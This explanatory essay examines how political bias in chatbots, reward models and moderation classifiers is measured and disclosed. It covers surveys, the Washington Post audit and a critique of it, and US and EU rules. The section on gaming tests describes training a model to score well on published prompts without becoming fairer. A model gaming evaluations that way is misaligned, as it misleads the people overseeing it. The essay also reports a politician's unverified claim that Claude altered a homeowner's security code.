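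A high score on paired prompts doesn't mean that people will find a chatbot neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford and Dartmouth study in which more than 10,000 Americans judged the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They rated models from xAI, the company behind Grok, as the second most left-leaning, although Grok 4 later scored 96% on Anthropic's test. The studies may have covered different versions of Grok, but the results are compatible regardless, because a chatbot could argue either side equally well on request and still choose the left's answer when someone asks what the government should do.

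Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's evaluation tests a reward model or a moderation classifier. A chatbot could pass both evaluations while a separate classifier blocked one party's harmless questions before they reached it. Pretraining could also cause a chatbot to fail both, even if its reward model had no slant.

OpenAI wrote that it built its evaluation to train models as well as test them. If it uses the grader's scores in training, the grader becomes a reward model, and someone should check it for political bias too.

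### What US and EU rules require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he calls "woke AI". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives), its specifications or its evaluations. If an agency cancels a contract over a violation the company didn't fix, the company pays to remove the model.

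In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies applying the order to get, at a minimum, the company's acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask about training, bias tests and content filters, but the guidance doesn't require error rates by political group. The order covers only models that generate text for users, so it doesn't apply to a classifier sold separately.

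A company can truthfully report that it did not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model that still has a political lean. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on true and false statements leaned left, although nobody had designed them to. Only a test of the model would reveal such a lean.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what an auditor of moderation classifiers needs. It requires online platforms, except small ones, to report at least once a year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report twice a year and give accuracy for each official EU language. The Act doesn't require platforms to break the figures down by politics. A platform that wrongly flags 3% of one party's harmless posts and 1% of the other's could report a single rate of 2%.

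Readers also need to know whether a platform's "error rate" is the share of harmless posts it flags or the share of its flags that are wrong. If a platform instead counts successful appeals, its error rate depends on which users appeal.

The EU law also lets approved researchers request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study certain risks to society, including those to elections. This data could support a proper political audit of moderation. It wouldn't help audit a reward model that an AI company uses only in training, because the law's moderation rules apply to what platforms do with users' content.

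### Vance's speech and its critics

Vice President JD Vance said in a speech in Alabama on December 1, 2026, that the makers of nearly every powerful AI model, except possibly Elon Musk, are "extremely progressive in their politics". He warned that without accountability they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat", according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He also called on Congress to pass free-speech protections for the AI era.

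His example was that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, which compares news coverage, notes that the outlets reported this without further detail. An outsider would need the homeowner's instructions, the code before and after, and the results of giving Claude the same task many times to judge the example. Even then, Claude's change might reflect a rule about race and gender rather than a preference for a party.

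In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objects that Vance excused the one developer "who's been caught doing it". Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives but not with liberals about abortion, which gives the charge some support. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* also found that, of seven chatbots, only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

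In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased*, Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms, asks companies to make their value systems clear so that people know what they are using. Her request is more useful than either side's argument about the developers, because neither argument establishes how a particular reward model or classifier behaves.

### What the Washington Post audit could measure

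Outsiders can test chatbots without a company's help, as the *Washington Post* did in 2026. It put political questions to several chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% of its answers and presented both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave exclusively left-leaning ones even more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

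The *Post* had told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, which leaves little room to present a second side. A critic repeated the test on two models and got similar results with the original instructions, then removed those instructions in stages.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5: left's arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left's arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
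| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions about form at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

On the fringe questions, few supporters of a party held the position the *Post* had assigned to their side. One was about using the military to conquer territory for resources. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left's answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right's. That seems a reasonable standard, since a chatbot that opposes wars of conquest isn't taking the Democrats' side against most Republicans.

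The criticism shows that the 80% figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but not that GPT-5.5 is unbiased. The critic had newer language models regrade the remaining 95 GPT-5.5 answers under stricter definitions. The graders found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of them and judged 67.4% to be left of center overall, though most only moderately. So the same 95 answers could be reported as 16% or 73% biased, depending on whether bias means leaving out the right's arguments or favoring the left's.

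Claude was more balanced than GPT-5.5 in every version. Comparisons between models given the same instructions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, though word limits could affect one model more than another.

Neither the *Post* nor its critic could tell from the answers why a chatbot leaned politically. The critic suggests several causes, including deference to experts, the international training data and the developers' politics, but any of them could produce the same answers. On tariffs, a chatbot might side with the current left because economists' evidence supports that position, because its reward model gives higher scores to the left's vocabulary, or both. Testing the reward model separately could help distinguish these explanations, but usually only the developer can do that.

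Outsiders can learn even less about moderation from its outputs. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question, but outsiders rarely see which posts a classifier flagged, and they can't calculate a false positive rate without the harmless posts it left alone. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) collects replies from scholars who had run into this limit. David Broniatowski's team found that Facebook removed vaccine-skeptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones, but the team worked from Facebook's published policies and couldn't assess whether Facebook had followed them. Andrew Guess saw no way to be reasonably certain whether recommendation algorithms are biased today without regular audits and data sharing.

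### What a useful disclosure would contain

A developer could answer most of these questions without releasing the model or its users' posts. Each item below rules out a different mistake.

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The written rule, with examples and the threshold | What the score is supposed to measure, and whether the rule itself treats the parties alike |
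| Who labeled the test posts, and how often each party's raters disagreed | Whether the "correct" answers could have a slant |
| Each group's base rate and flag rate | How much of the gap in flags comes from a gap in violations |
| Each group's false positive and false negative rates, with counts | Who loses harmless posts, and whose violations stay up |
| Calibration for each group | Whether the same score means the same risk for both |
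| Results of identity swaps, including slogans and links | Whether the model reacts to party or to a sign of it |
| The fairness criterion the developer chose, and why | Which inequality the developer decided to accept |
| All the figures again after any fix | Whether the fix worked, and what it cost |

The labels matter most, because every later figure except the flag rate and the swap results depends on them. Companies are probably most reluctant to publish their fairness criterion. No realistic classifier can pass every fairness test when base rates differ, so a company that states its choice also admits which test it fails.

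An outsider would need different figures for a reward model because it has no threshold. The developer could publish the instructions to raters, the raters' politics, and how often supporters of each party preferred the left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers. It could also report how often the model ranks true claims above false ones for each side, and how much its preferences move when only the user's party changes. The developer could also compare the chatbot's answers before and after training on the scores.

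### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a discussion site uses a classifier to put warning labels on posts that harass a named person. The site allows insults aimed at a political party. It tests the classifier on 10,000 posts by volunteers who have stated their party. Three raters from each party judge every post without seeing who wrote it, and a post counts as a violation only if a majority of each party's raters say it is one. All numbers here are invented.

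| Invented results | Party A, before the fix | Party A, after the fix | Party B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts tested | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations (base rate) | 200 (4.0%) | 200 (4.0%) | 100 (2.0%) |
| Flags (flag rate) | 304 (6.1%) | 252 (5.0%) | 129 (2.6%) |
| Harmless posts flagged (false positive rate) | 144 (3.0%) | 96 (2.0%) | 49 (1.0%) |
| Violations missed (false negative rate) | 40 (20%) | 44 (22%) | 20 (20%) |
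| Precision | 53% | 62% | 62% |
| Violations among posts scoring 0.7 to 0.8 | 58% | 74% | 75% |

Before the fix, party A's posts got 2.4 times as many flags as party B's, but its supporters broke the rule only twice as often. By Chouldechova's equation, if the classifier had had the same precision and false negative rate for party A as for party B, the difference in base rates would have given party A a false positive rate of about 2.0%. The actual rate was 3.0%, so the classifier flagged nearly 50 more of party A's harmless posts than base rates could explain.

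The swaps suggest that the extra false positives came from party A's campaign slogan. Adding the slogan to a harmless post raised its score by 0.11 on average, whereas changing one party's name to the other's flipped 0.5% of decisions, no more than swapping gardeners for chess players did. After the developer added harmless posts containing the slogan to the training data, the extra false positives disappeared. The retrained classifier missed four more of party A's violations than before, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

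The site chose equal precision as its fairness criterion because readers should be able to trust a warning label equally on either party's posts. After the fix, precision is 62% for both parties. Party A's harmless posts are still twice as likely to be labeled, and someone who thinks false positive rates should be equal can see that and object. The disagreement would then be about the site's choice of criterion rather than whether the classifier has a hidden slant.

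The disclosure also lets a skeptic test the labels. In this example, the majority of party A's raters disagreed with the majority of party B's on 120 posts, 90 of them written by party A's supporters. If a majority from either party were enough to label a post a violation, the base rates would be 5.8% for party A and 2.6% for party B, instead of 4.0% and 2.0%. Party A's rate would still be about twice party B's, so the labeling rule doesn't create the difference in violations.

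### Privacy

To report error rates by party, a company has to know which party each post's author supports. Most platforms don't ask users this, and inferring party support for millions of people would create a sensitive database that the company could misuse or a government could demand. EU law gives political opinions special protection because of risks like these.

An audit doesn't require knowing every user's politics. Identity swaps and matched statements can be tested without any users. To measure error rates, a company can recruit volunteers, as the invented site did, and have an outside group hold the party labels and return only totals. It can also use legislators' public posts, because their party is already known.

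Both substitutes make an audit less accurate. Volunteers may behave better than other users, and politicians don't write like ordinary people. A classifier could make few mistakes on either sample and many on angry posts by other users. An auditor could partly check this by comparing the volunteers' overall flag rate with the site's. A large difference would be a clear warning that the error rates may differ too, but a close match wouldn't prove that they are the same.

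### Gaming the tests

A company that knows the test can train its model for it. A chatbot might learn to write equally long answers to Anthropic's paired prompts without becoming fairer in conversations unlike those prompts. Publishing the prompts, as Anthropic did, lets outsiders check the work but also makes this kind of training easier.

An auditor can publish the method and half of the questions and keep the other half secret. If a chatbot scores 97% on the public half and 85% on the secret half, and earlier models scored equally well on both, the developer has probably trained on the public questions. For the same reason, an auditor should test classifiers on new posts. The invented site measured its fix on the posts that had revealed the problem, so its "after" figures may be too good.

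If a platform reveals which slogans raise scores or exactly where the threshold is, people who harass others may learn to keep their scores just below it. The platform could share these details only with approved researchers and publish the error rates, which are of little use to someone trying to avoid a flag.

### Political pressure

The most serious objection to disclosure is that officials will use the figures to demand changes that suit them. "Party A gets twice as many labels" fits in a headline more easily than an explanation of base rates. Jackson reports that critics across the political spectrum feared the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry into "tech censorship" would end in partisan control over moderation. Brookings warns that chatbots would lose people's trust if companies made them more conservative to please the administration. Companies already publish under political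 pressure, and Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic promoted its even-handedness as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

Secrecy doesn't prevent the pressure, though. Vance and Ferguson both made their accusations without any published error rates, and a company that had published its rates could cite them in response instead of only denying the accusation.

That reply is weaker when the official doesn't care whether the figures show bias. The US order adds to the risk because the government both judges a model's neutrality and is a large customer, so a company may change a fair model to keep a contract. If an auditor whom neither the company nor the agency could dismiss published the same figures for everyone, outsiders could at least see such a change. If a new version missed far more of one party's violations, for example, they could ask who had wanted the change.
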